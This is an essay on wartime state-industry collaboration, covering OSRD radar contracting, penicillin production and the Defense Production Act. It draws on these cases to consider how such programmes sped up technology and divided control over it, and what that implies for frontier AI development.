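# Government-industry collaboration in wartime technology programmes and its effect on the speed of AI development

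## How states and firms work together in war, and what speed and control mean

In wartime, governments have often paid private companies to develop and make new technology and told them what to make first. In some cases, they have also built the companies' factories or taken over their management. The United States did this on a large scale in the Second World War, when it worked with universities and firms on radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. Governments and companies have since worked together in similar ways on COVID-19 vaccines and, in Ukraine, on drones. These cases raise the questions of how much sooner the technology arrived because of the state's involvement and who controlled it once it existed. Both questions now apply to artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. Some writers have proposed a national AI project,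 in which a state would pool money, chips and staff to build such models itself or with the companies.

Much American practice goes back to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that organised US war research under the engineer Vannevar Bush. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, Gross and Sampat (2021) draw on its record to argue that urgency changes how a government should fund research. In peacetime, the main economic question is whether markets spend too little on research. In a crisis, spending too little usually does far more harm than spending too much, so a government can reasonably pay for rival efforts at the same problem, build factories for products that may fail, and choose the fastest contractor over the cheapest.

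### The levers

A *cost-plus contract* repays a firm's costs and adds a fee, so the state carries the risk. It suits work that nobody can price in advance, but it gives the firm little reason to economise. The OSRD's research contracts also repaid costs, covering overhead at 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms. Gross and Sampat explain that this made it worthwhile for both to lend out their best people.

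An *advance purchase commitment* is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or has not yet been shown to work. In 2020 the US government ordered COVID-19 vaccine doses months before the trial results came in. If payment depends on delivery, the firm still bears the risk of technical failure, and the state removes only the risk that nobody will buy the product.

A *priority rating* is a legal order that puts a government purchase ahead of a supplier's other work. Under the US system, a rated contract takes precedence over lower-rated and unrated work, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The US government used these ratings for vaccine-related contracts during the pandemic. A rating doesn't create new capacity, so speeding up one buyer's order often delays another's.

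With *state-financed plant*, the government pays for the factory, so the firm does not risk being left with a useless building when the war ends. Sometimes the state keeps ownership and hires a company to run the factory, which is then called a government-owned, contractor-operated plant. The US Army owned the factories that made uranium and plutonium for the first atomic bombs, while DuPont and other companies operated them.

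Firms can also pool patents and know-how, which competition law normally discourages. In June 2026 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 so that munitions makers could work together on production bottlenecks. Regulators might otherwise deem such collaboration anti-competitive, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Coordination takes time to set up before it saves any, and in this case the preparations took nine months.

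Secrecy rules can slow the development of technology. In 1940 Congress empowered the US patent office to order that an invention be kept secret and to withhold its patent while the order lasted. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that by the height of the war these orders covered more than half of the patents in fields such as radar, cryptography and atomic energy, and 90 percent in some fields. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but Gross also found that they blocked commercial use and held back follow-on invention, and that affected firms that did not supply the government moved away from patenting in those fields. A state that uses secrecy to protect its lead may therefore slow progress in the wider field on which that lead depends.

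### The Defense Production Act

The munitions agreements rest on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. The original act also gave the president power to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control credit, but Congress let those powers lapse after the war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. Only Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

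Priority ratings come from Title I, which lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other orders when he deems this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market.

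Under Title III, the government can expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. The loans can also fund "the development of technological processes", so the title covers engineering as well as production. The president must generally first determine that certain conditions hold, and an act of Congress is required if purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for one industrial shortfall together exceed $50 million. In a national emergency, the president can waive some of the title's conditions. Title VII contains the definitions and lets the government set up voluntary agreements among firms and keep a reserve of industry executives whom it can call into service.

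Title I of the Defense Production Act plainly covers an order for something a company already sells. It is open to dispute whether it also covers an order for something the company has never made, or for its usual product on terms it offers to nobody. The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply, or one from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A government lawyer could answer that the statute refers broadly to materials and services, and that the executive can rewrite its own rules. US officials have already threatened AI companies with the act, and the credibility of such a threat depends on this unsettled question. None of the three titles revives the old power to requisition property, but officials can use the act's funds to buy equity in companies. A pending House bill would set terms for such purchases.

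During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make suppliers fill vaccine-related contracts first and to pay producers of medical supplies to expand. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since the 2020 fiscal year, $11 billion of it through two pandemic laws. The money and orders affected supply rather than the discovery of the vaccines.

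Later presidents have stretched the idea of national defence to include clean energy, minerals and fossil fuels. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. The same broad reading of national defence could cover power and chips for AI. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that a tool for war mobilisation has become a general way for presidents to intervene in the economy. Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, is more sympathetic to the law's purpose but judges that, although it has filled gaps in emergencies, it has had mixed results in making lasting improvements to the defence industry. If she is right, the act is better at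 redirecting existing capacity than at building new capacity.

Most of the act is temporary law, though a few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in recent decades, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, lawyers writing at Inside Government Contracts explained that agencies could make no new awards under the act, while contractors generally carried on with work already funded. The act is in force as of late October 2026 because a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026) moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026.

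The House bill would extend the rest to 2031 and limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The new limit may restrict the president less than it appears to, because he declares national emergencies himself.

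### Four stages that can go faster

A claim that a programme "sped up" a technology can refer to any of four stages. *Discovery* establishes that an effect or method exists. A *working prototype* is one device, drug or program that does the job. *Mass production* makes it in the quantity and quality users need. *Use in the field* begins when trained people rely on it in real conditions. James Conant, Bush's deputy, described a similar sequence when he wrote that the basic problem of mobilising science was to connect the laboratory, the pilot plant, the factory and the battlefront.

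Each stage is held back by different shortages. Discovery needs ideas and people who can test them, a prototype needs engineers and trial runs, production needs machines, materials and workers, and use in the field needs training, repair and commanders willing to change their habits. Extra money for one stage may do nothing for the next. For American munitions in 2026, the bottleneck was production. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that analysts estimated the war against Iran may have consumed more than half of the US stock of four critical munitions, and that the defence secretary testified that replacing what the forces had used could take "months to years". A laboratory breakthrough would do little to shorten that wait, because the designs already exist and the armed forces know how to use them.

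Suppose a hypothetical programme takes eight years: three for discovery, two for the prototype, two for the factory and one for introduction into the field. Halving the prototype stage saves one year. Building the factory while engineers are still working on the prototype saves two, although no single stage becomes faster. The risk of this overlap is that the factory may not suit the finished prototype. If the factory has to wait until year six for scarce machine tools, finishing the prototype earlier saves no time.

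The OSRD managed the links between stages as well as the research. It paid for small first production runs and field tests, and it passed soldiers' complaints back to the designers. Gross and Sampat give the example of a radar set that must work in freezing conditions. An engineer who knows this at the start avoids a redesign later. At the prototype stage, the agency saved time by trying several approaches at once. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium isotopes would work on an industrial scale, so it backed several until one succeeded.

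### Why the time gained is hard to measure

The *counterfactual speed-up* is how much earlier a technology arrived than it would have without the programme. Historians can look up when the technology arrived, but they have to estimate when it would have arrived without the programme.

War makes it harder to estimate how much a government programme speeds up development, because war also changes demand, rules and motives. Firms would have worked faster on radar or antibiotics even without a government research office, because armies wanted to buy them. Governments also suspend rules in wartime, such as limits on cooperation between competitors. And many American firms and scientists wanted to help win the war and might have accepted much poorer terms. Anyone who simply compares wartime with peacetime will attribute the effects of all these changes to the programme.

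Earlier research also makes it hard to judge how much a wartime programme itself sped up the work. OSRD leaders thought that basic science should be done before a crisis, and that during the war "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". COVID-19 vaccines likewise grew out of years of work on messenger RNA. A programme that begins when the science is ready will look fast, but the same programme might have achieved little ten years earlier. Anyone who wants to repeat a wartime success therefore needs to know how much of the science was already done when the programme began.

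Success stories tend to omit the research that the war effort interrupted. It pushed some fields forward but disrupted others, so a gain in radar may have come with losses elsewhere that nobody has dated. Fewer historians study failed programmes, and Gross and Sampat list the search for examples of them among the open questions.

Historians can partly estimate how much a wartime programme sped up a technology by comparing it with a rival country's effort, expert forecasts made at the time, or the rate of progress before the war. Economists can compare places and fields that received more wartime money with those that received less. Gross and Sampat did this for the OSRD and found that the regions most heavily engaged in war research had decades of growth in invention, along with new firms and jobs. This is good evidence that the programme changed the direction and geography of American technology,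 but it does not show how many months earlier radar arrived. Any such estimate should carry a wide margin of error.

### Four kinds of control

"Control", like "speed", can mean several things. A government may own a technology, have the right to decide what people use it for, have access to it, or control information about how it works. Wartime contracts have often deliberately divided these forms of control among different parties.

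The OSRD's patent policy divided control between firms and the state. Bush wanted firms to cooperate, so he often let them keep the patents on inventions the government had paid for, along with the civilian market. The state kept only a royalty-free licence for military use. A secrecy order divided control differently, since the inventor still had the invention but could not publish or patent it until the government lifted the order. In a government-owned, contractor-operated plant, the state holds the title, but the company's engineers may have much of the practical knowledge, so a state that fell out with its contractor might be unable to run the factory. A priority rating gives a buyer an earlier place in the queue but no other control.

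The division of control between government and firms also shifts once the emergency ends, and the terms agreed to speed up wartime work can decide who holds the technology afterwards. The OSRD closed in 1947, but many participating firms kept patents, skills and market positions gained through its contracts. Senator Harley Kilgore and his allies objected that the government had given away rights to inventions that taxpayers had paid for. Vannevar Bush's side could reply that firms which expected to lose their patents might have held back their best people when speed mattered most. The same dispute arose again over COVID-19 vaccines.

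The distinctions between using, possessing and being able to build a technology are even sharper with AI. A ministry that uses a model through a company's servers receives the model's output but does not possess the model, and the company's terms of service may forbid some of the uses the ministry intends. If the ministry holds its own copy, the company has much less control over those uses, but the ministry may still be unable to build the next version.

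### The inputs to AI progress

Progress in AI depends on four main inputs. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It depends on how many specialised chips the developer has, how fast they are and how long they run, and large numbers of chips need a lot of electricity. *Algorithms* are the methods of training, and a better method reaches the same performance with less compute. *Data* are the text, images, code and recorded feedback from which a model learns. *Skilled staff* design the methods, run the experiments and maintain the machines. One input can partly replace another, as when a better method makes up for a shortage of chips, but they also depend on one another, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Wartime powers work better on some of these inputs than on others. A state can finance power stations and chip factories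 or give its own chip orders priority, much as it did with steel and machine tools, but it cannot use priority ratings to obtain ideas that researchers have not yet had. Mass production is also different for AI, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing, though running it for millions of users takes many chips.

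## Radar: contract research under the Office of Scientific Research and Development

Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes, so it works in fog and darkness. Improving it was the largest programme of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and the work began before the agency had that name. On 12 June 1940 Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a proposal for a National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Roosevelt created the committee on 27 June, and its eight members first met on 2 July. They had no other staff, and their money came from the president's discretionary budget.

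At that first meeting the members decided to contract research out rather than do it themselves. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this a radical move, because the federal government then paid for very little outside research except in agriculture. In June 1941 Roosevelt placed the committee inside the new OSRD. Congress funded the OSRD, which could also pay for development and for medical research, including work on penicillin. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first fiscal year to $142.5 million in the third. By the end, total spending had reached $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

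### From a military need to a contract

Ideas for research came from the armed services, Allied governments and the agency's own scientists. A section of civilian specialists turned each idea into a short proposal that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and time. The committee voted on proposals every week and passed them to Bush, who made the final decision. Urgent requests could go straight to him, and he could authorise them immediately. He required first that a project help to win the current war, so advanced rocketry, which he saw as a weapon for later wars, had a lower priority. The agency was usually shorter of good scientists than of money.

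In the summer of 1940 the committee surveyed universities about their laboratories, staff and current research, and its officials called the resulting list "the Bible". After Pearl Harbor they also surveyed industrial laboratories, looking for firms that could take a device from laboratory trials towards production and might later manufacture it. Because speed mattered more than cost, they favoured the universities and firms that needed the fewest new staff and the least new equipment. They expected and accepted complaints that the money would go to a few places.

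The contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and submit a final report by a set date. The contract described the objective in general terms and left the method to the researchers. The government was buying research rather than a device that met a specification, so a contractor could try something risky, fail, and still fulfil the contract. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that the agency would extend them if the work went well. This let the agency drop a weak project without a dispute over whether anyone had broken the contract.

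A project could pass OSRD review within a week, and contractors nearly always started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract. This is one of the few time savings in the programme that can be roughly quantified, although it applied only to the start of each project. Much of the evidence comes from insiders such as Irvin Stewart, OSRD's secretary, and Gross and Sampat warn that these insiders had their own policy aims when they wrote the agency's history.

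### Who got the patents

The committee's first contracts gave the government sole power to decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign. As Stewart later explained, the committee was asking companies to take their best people off their own problems and lend them to the government at cost. A company might bring years of know-how to the work, slightly adapt something it had already invented, and then lose the right to use the result. The government might even license the invention to a competitor and refuse a license to the company that had made it.

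After long negotiations the committee wrote a second clause, known as the "long form". It let firms keep their patents in return for the irrevocable military licence described earlier. The committee had wanted the licence to cover all government uses but could not secure this. Contractors had to report every invention before settling the contract. If a contractor chose not to file for a patent, the government could file instead, and the contractor received a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence.

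The original clause, now called the "short form", remained in use where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. It covered medical research and most radar research, so the government had title to most of the radar inventions it paid for. The agency also moved its early fission contracts to the short form once a bomb looked possible. Bargaining could explain the difference between the clauses. An electronics company had paid for its know-how and could refuse to share it, whereas a university hosting a new, publicly funded laboratory had less to lose.

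OSRD also ran a patent programme for radar alone. Every month, representatives of the radar laboratories and the armed services met to share the inventions they meant to patent, settle conflicts and agree how broad each claim should be. The meetings dealt with legal rights, but even with those rights the government needed the manufacturers to make radar sets.

### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

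Scientists understood the basic physics of radar before the war. Britain had built Chain Home, a series of radar stations that gave short notice of incoming aircraft, but the Cambridge Historical Society in Massachusetts notes that its range was very limited and that better radar needed higher frequencies. American sets of 1940 also used long waves. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) lists a navy set with a wavelength of 1.5 metres and an army set with a wavelength of 3 metres.

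Wavelength matters because it determines how large an antenna must be. The angular width of a radar beam, θ, is roughly the wavelength λ divided by the width of the antenna D:

θ ≈ λ / D

A narrow radar beam locates a target more precisely than a wide one. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an antenna can be one-fifteenth as wide as one working at 1.5 metres and produce an equally narrow beam, which makes it small enough for an aircraft. Generating enough power at such short wavelengths was difficult, but by 1940 British researchers had solved the problem with the cavity magnetron, a compact tube that produces microwaves.

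Britain lacked the time and resources to exploit the magnetron fully. In the autumn of 1940, Sir Henry Tizard led a mission to the United States that traded data, blueprints and prototypes of many British technologies for American ones. The magnetron was the most important technology Britain shared. Hackaday compares it to a bar of soap, and in an American test it produced more than 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres.

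The NDRC already had a Microwave Committee under Alfred Loomis, who had experimented with radio detection in his private laboratory in Tuxedo Park, New York. Several US corporations were keen to take on the work, according to Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII*, but Loomis wanted a new organisation that could draw on industry, the military and universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a few scientists with microwave experience and could attract more, and it was close to the sea and to Boston's airport, where researchers could test equipment. MIT's president, Karl Compton, ran the NDRC division responsible for detection, and Bush had been MIT's vice president. In *America, Jump-started*, the working paper for their later study of OSRD's long-run effects, Gross and Sampat (2020) allow that these connections may have contributed to the choice of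 MIT.

The Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, took its name from a field that then seemed to have no military use, to mislead anyone curious about it. Work began on 10 November 1940, several months before MIT and the government completed a contract. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, directed a first group of about 20 scientists. According to the American Institute of Physics, their first three projects were microwaves, accurate radar for aiming guns, and aircraft navigation. By January 1941 the staff were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings. In February the army asked them to make experimental sets for its planes.

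The Radiation Laboratory (Rad Lab) then grew very fast. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, it had 3,500 staff at its peak in 1945 and spent close to $4 million a month, though other counts of the staff are nearer to 4,000. OSRD's contracts with MIT came to $106.8 million, and 94 percent of that, about $100 million, went to the Rad Lab. In *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, DuBridge described it as a "quasi-governmental agency", which is a fair description because the government paid for it, a university hosted it, and scientists from universities and industry staffed it.

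Someone proposed dividing the work among several universities because the laboratory had become too large to run well. The NDRC refused because it thought the parts of a radar system depended too much on one another, and that a split would make secrecy and coordination harder. It did separate the work on jamming enemy radar, which had different aims and stricter security. Frederick Terman of Stanford led that group, which moved to Harvard as the Radio Research Laboratory and grew to about 800 people.

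### What the firms did

Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry Gyroscope worked with the Rad Lab from the beginning. They supplied components, developed some equipment jointly with it, and exchanged technical staff. A subsidiary of Research Corporation, a foundation, made experimental parts in its model shop. The foundation's *Research Corp MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012) values this wartime output at $12 million, on a "no-profit and no-loss" basis.

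At first the scientists thought they could simply build a rough working model and hand it to a manufacturer to make in quantity. This didn't work, because few companies had the facilities and experience to build radar, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Hundreds of subcontractors made the parts. They had to train engineers and design special tools, and some had to find new ways of packing the equipment for shipment.

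Under the arrangement that replaced the simple handover, a company sent its engineers to the Rad Lab to learn about the device and prepare drawings. The company and the laboratory then made and tested prototypes before the company set up its production line. Representatives of the manufacturer, the laboratory and the army or navy met often to settle designs, schedules, subcontractors and specifications. In the last years of the war, manufacturers' engineers often joined a project at the start, and the laboratory's scientists followed it into the factory.

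The laboratory also made small emergency batches itself, but industry did most of the manufacturing. MIT News credits the Rad Lab with having "constructed" $1.5 billion worth of radar. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes the same $1.5 billion as industrial production from the laboratory's designs, which fits the rest of the history much better. By 1945 the US military had bought more than $3 billion of radar, so the Rad Lab's designs accounted for about half of it. For each dollar OSRD spent at the laboratory, factories produced about $15 of radar from its designs, paid for by military orders. Without orders on that scale, the research would have achieved little.

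### Into the field

New equipment often fared badly in its first military trials. Testers without expert help made up their own tests, misused the device or drew the wrong conclusions. OSRD therefore sent scientists into the field with the equipment, and later set up an Office of Field Service to do this. Its staff tried to keep users from giving up on a set after early faults or relying on it for jobs it could not do. At the front and at military bases, Rad Lab scientists worked out tactics, operating procedures and maintenance, and helped train the crews. Radar needed this support more than a new medicine did, because the armed forces had to build a corps of trained operators.

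Cooperation with the services was uneven. The Naval Research Laboratory, which had worked on radio detection before the war, saw the NDRC as a competitor, so Bush bypassed it by winning the support of other navy offices. Liaison officers changed jobs so often that projects lost their military contacts. OSRD's own divisions also quarrelled, especially over gun-aiming radar, which both the radar and fire-control divisions could claim.

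According to a 1946 MIT history quoted by Gross and Sampat, five years of work advanced knowledge in the field by 25 years. MIT was praising its own laboratory, so this figure should not count as an estimate of how much time the Rad Lab saved. The laboratory did produce a prototype very quickly, testing complete sets within about three months of starting work and receiving a request from the army a month later. However, the crucial discovery came from Britain, and both the British and several American companies would have continued with microwave radar without the Rad Lab. The laboratory probably saved more time on the wide range of sets in use by 1945, more than 100 systems in all, than on the first set, but the record does not show how many months or years.

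### Effects after the war

The Rad Lab closed on 31 December 1945 and most of its staff went back to universities. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares places with more and less OSRD research. It draws on the agency's archives for records of its more than 2,200 research contracts and the patents that came out of them, and links these to the full record of US patents.

Their unit of comparison is a "cluster", meaning one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD rate, which is the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then estimated this equation for the years 1930 to 1970:

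ln(patents in county i, field c, year t) = βₜ × ln(OSRD rate of that cluster) + αᵢ꜀ + δₜ + error

The term α absorbs permanent differences between clusters, and δ absorbs nationwide changes in each year. The coefficient β for each year measures how far clusters with more OSRD research had pulled ahead, compared with 1930. If OSRD money merely went to places that were already growing faster, β should rise before 1940, but it does not. It rises during the war, drops back when the war ends, and then climbs for two decades.

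Doubling a cluster's OSRD rate, for instance from 5 to 10 percent, was associated with 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels. By 1970, the clusters with the heaviest OSRD involvement were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with none. In Middlesex County, an extreme case, electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1960 had reached ten times its pre-war level.

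Gross and Sampat also looked into why a temporary programme had such lasting effects. The growth came from other firms moving into these clusters and new ones starting there. Patents that cited OSRD inventions do not account for it, nor do patents from firms that had held OSRD contracts. They conclude that the war work concentrated skills and companies in these places, which then attracted more. In the working paper they report that the largest patent holder's share of a cluster's patents fell over time, so places that had depended on one company came to have many.

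The evidence on jobs is weaker. In the 2022 revision of the working paper, Gross and Sampat estimated that 1980 employment in electrical and electronic manufacturing was roughly 90 percent higher in counties that had produced related OSRD patents than in those that had not. They had no comparable figures from before the war, so they could not check whether these counties were already ahead. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), reports that doubling the number of OSRD patents was associated with 60 to 65 percent higher employment in the 1970s. Both versions found a positive relationship, but they used different measures, and neither number deserves much weight as a precise effect.

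OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, which limits what Gross and Sampat's study can prove about causes. The effect they find on patenting comes entirely from counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s, and mainly from electrical and electronic technology. Parallel growth before the war makes it less likely that these counties were already pulling ahead, but they might still have done so after 1945 without OSRD, when electronics took off. Gross and Sampat tested whether Cold War research money explains the result by controlling for the share of each cluster's later patents that the government funded, and the effect hardly changed. But this control covers research that led to patents, not the equipment the military bought. Large orders for radar and missiles could have drawn companies to the same counties.

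The comparison also measures a gap between places rather than a gain for the country. If an engineer moved from a neglected county to Middlesex, the gap would widen with no national gain, and patenting did decline in some clusters that had received little OSRD research. A separate comparison of the United States with Britain and France addresses the national effect. By 1970, according to NBER's summary, US patenting in the technologies that OSRD had backed was more than 50 percent higher. This is reasonable evidence that the country as a whole moved towards electronics and communications, though Cold War demand may have pushed America in that direction more strongly than it pushed Britain or France.

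### Where the model does not transfer

Bush advised the government to "proceed with caution in carrying over the methods which work in wartime" to peacetime research. Gross and Sampat partly agree. They think OSRD's methods suit acute crises in which many different problems need research at once, and give several reasons the methods may fail elsewhere.

One difference between OSRD's radar work and climate research is the customer. OSRD developed radar for armed services that took part in the research, bought the product and could order their own people to use it. Climate research has to serve companies and households across the world, many of which have already invested in older equipment and will replace it only if it suits them. It also needs cooperation among many more governments than the wartime alliance did, and some powerful interests stand to lose. Gross and Sampat accept that the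 differences are large, but still consider OSRD a better comparison for climate research than the atomic bomb project, because OSRD pursued many goals for many users.

Scientists were also unusually motivated. The United States conscripted more than 10 million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in the forces. By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists. An agency offering the same contracts in a less united country might attract far fewer of the scientists it wanted.

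American research has also changed since 1940. OSRD could survey the field and choose from hundreds of firms and dozens of universities. The country now has thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 active research universities, and federal agencies long ago adopted some of the practices OSRD invented, such as paying for overhead. Central coordination would therefore add less in some fields than it did then. It helps most when projects depend on one another or compete for the same scarce people. Otherwise, it can waste managers' limited time.

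For future emergencies, Gross and Sampat suggest special crisis contracts at existing agencies, or a separate research agency that the government would activate when needed. But OSRD moved quickly partly because it was new and had few rules to follow, and an agency that waited years for a crisis would probably acquire the rules and habits that OSRD lacked.

### A few universities and firms

Senator Harley Kilgore, who objected to OSRD's patent terms, also thought it relied too heavily on big business and a handful of universities. The spending figures support his view, especially on the universities. MIT received 23 percent of OSRD's research money, the California Institute of Technology 17 percent and Harvard 6 percent, and leaders of all three sat on the NDRC. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent. The ten largest firms received only 12.5 percent, with Western Electric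 first at $15.2 million, but large companies gained more from the war than their research contracts show, because orders for finished equipment were much larger.

Bush defended the policy by arguing that the agency needed results in months, so it went to the places that already had the people and the laboratories. This argument is strong for radar, because the parts of the work depended closely on one another. Kilgore believed that the policy had slowed wartime technology by leaving out small firms, independent inventors and less famous universities. His claim is hard to test because nobody tried the alternative. Gross and Sampat find it "hard to argue with the results" that OSRD obtained, but they side with Kilgore on the later consequences, because their evidence shows research concentrating in the places the agency had favoured.

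In 1944 Kilgore proposed a National Science Foundation that would spread money across regions and institutions and keep the resulting patents in public ownership. Bush responded in 1945 with a plan for an agency run by scientists that would fund the best researchers wherever they were. Congress created the foundation in 1950, largely following Bush's plan, and gave it a small budget. By then the military and other agencies had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts, and federal research money still went mostly to a few places.

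## Penicillin and COVID-19 vaccines: rival firms under state coordination

The Radiation Laboratory gathered most American radar research in one place. Penicillin work could not be centralised in this way because the people who knew how to make drugs in bulk worked for competing companies. OSRD's Committee on Medical Research (CMR), which began work in the summer of 1941 with about a tenth of the weapons side's budget, had to persuade these companies to work on the same problem and share at least some of their findings. Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme, faced a related task in 2020 with far more money.

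### From Oxford to Peoria

Penicillin is an antibiotic that certain moulds make in tiny amounts. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, discovered it in 1928, when a mould that had contaminated one of his plates killed the bacteria. The broth in which he grew the mould varied in strength and contained very little penicillin, which he could not extract. *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (Costello, 1966) quotes his 1940 verdict that "the trouble of making it seemed not worthwhile".

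An Oxford team under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain worked out how to extract penicillin. They tested it on animals in May 1940 and treated their first patient in January 1941. They had so little of it that they limited the early trials to children, hoping that children would need smaller doses. To make it, staff filled shallow pans with broth, added the mould, waited about ten days and drew off the liquid. Costello puts the cost of turning Fleming's finding into a workable drug at about $75,000. The British chemical firm that Oxford first approached about large-scale production could not take it on, apparently because the war had left it short of supplies and staff. Part of the time the American programme later gained therefore made up for a delay that the war had caused in Britain.

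In July 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took samples of the mould to the United States. One of their first stops was the Department of Agriculture's Northern Regional Research Laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, which had been looking for uses for corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch. At the first meeting a Peoria scientist, Dr Coghill, suggested deep-tank fermentation, in which the mould grows throughout the liquid rather than only on its surface. This method lets a few skilled workers with one large tank replace many people tending pans.

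Corn-steep liquor also proved a good food for the mould. After a worldwide search for better strains, the most productive one came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*. Together, these changes cut the amount of broth needed to make penicillin. Costello reports that a million units, roughly enough to treat one patient, took about 210 litres in the early years and half a litre by 1945.

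### Bringing in the drug companies

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush and the Committee on Medical Research (CMR) met the research directors of Merck, Pfizer, Squibb and Lederle. Merck had begun to study penicillin in 1939 and Pfizer had funded research at Columbia University since 1940, but no company was making it in quantity. *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* (Sampat, 2022) reports that three of the firms would not commit to sharing information. Merck was willing but worried that sharing would break antitrust law.

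The second meeting took place in December. According to MIT Technology Review, the industry agreed to cooperate ten days after Pearl Harbor. Merck said it would share its findings if the Justice Department allowed it. The other firms agreed to send CMR regular reports and let it decide what to circulate. This was a smaller concession than opening their laboratories to a competitor, because the reports went through a public body that could withhold commercially sensitive details. CMR also negotiated antitrust waivers.

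The government owned Peoria's work, so it needed no such protection. At the December meeting the four companies received copies of the Agriculture Department's patent application for deep-tank fermentation, and the department later licensed its patents free of charge to any qualified applicant. In 1942 Merck and Squibb went further than the other firms by signing an agreement to exchange all their research and production information and to own the resulting inventions jointly. The agreement, which Pfizer joined that year, ran until 1945 and was open to any firm that had made a definite contribution of its own.

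The four companies paid for their own work on natural penicillin and took no OSRD contracts for it. Sampat suggests that the government's patent terms, or the fear of too much government control, may have deterred them. The state helped in other ways. The War Production Board (WPB), which controlled wartime industrial supplies, wrote to 175 possible producers and eventually worked with 20, providing materials, technical advice and some money. The government built some of the plants itself. Companies built others at their own expense because they saw a large wartime market in which the government paid cost-plus prices. A 1945 book quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* puts spending on penicillin plants at more than $20 million, over 250 times Costello's estimate for the Oxford research.

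Pfizer was well placed to make penicillin in tanks because it already made citric acid by deep fermentation. In March 1944 it began production in a former ice factory in Brooklyn with 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

The state also decided who received the drug. CMR obtained penicillin from the companies, at first free and later at cost, and spent about 8 percent of its budget on supplies for testing. A committee of medical experts gave it to hospitals free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. Rival producers thus contributed to one body of clinical evidence, which no single company could have assembled as quickly.

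### Output and price

The table's annual totals from 1943 onwards come from HistoryNet, and the 1942 estimate comes from Gross and Sampat. The last column uses an assumed dose of a million units per patient.

| Year | US output | Patients this could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Very little | Fewer than one in the summer |
| 1942 | About 40 million units a month | About 40 a month |
| 1943 | 21 billion units | About 21,000 |
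| 1944 | 1,633 billion units | About 1.6 million |
| 1945 | 7,052 billion units | About 7 million |

Chester Keefer, the official known as the "penicillin czar", recalled that by the spring of 1942 there was enough penicillin for one patient, so firms probably reached 40 million units a month only later that year. MIT Technology Review gives a slightly lower total for 1945, just over 6.8 trillion units. These differences don't change the pattern of growth, which was steepest as large plants opened in early 1944. Time's *Science* page reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, a third more than in April and 250 times as much as a year before.

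The price of penicillin was $20 a dose in July 1943, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service. Gross and Sampat report that the cost of making 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1 during the programme, and Costello gives a price of 30 cents for the same quantity in 1947.

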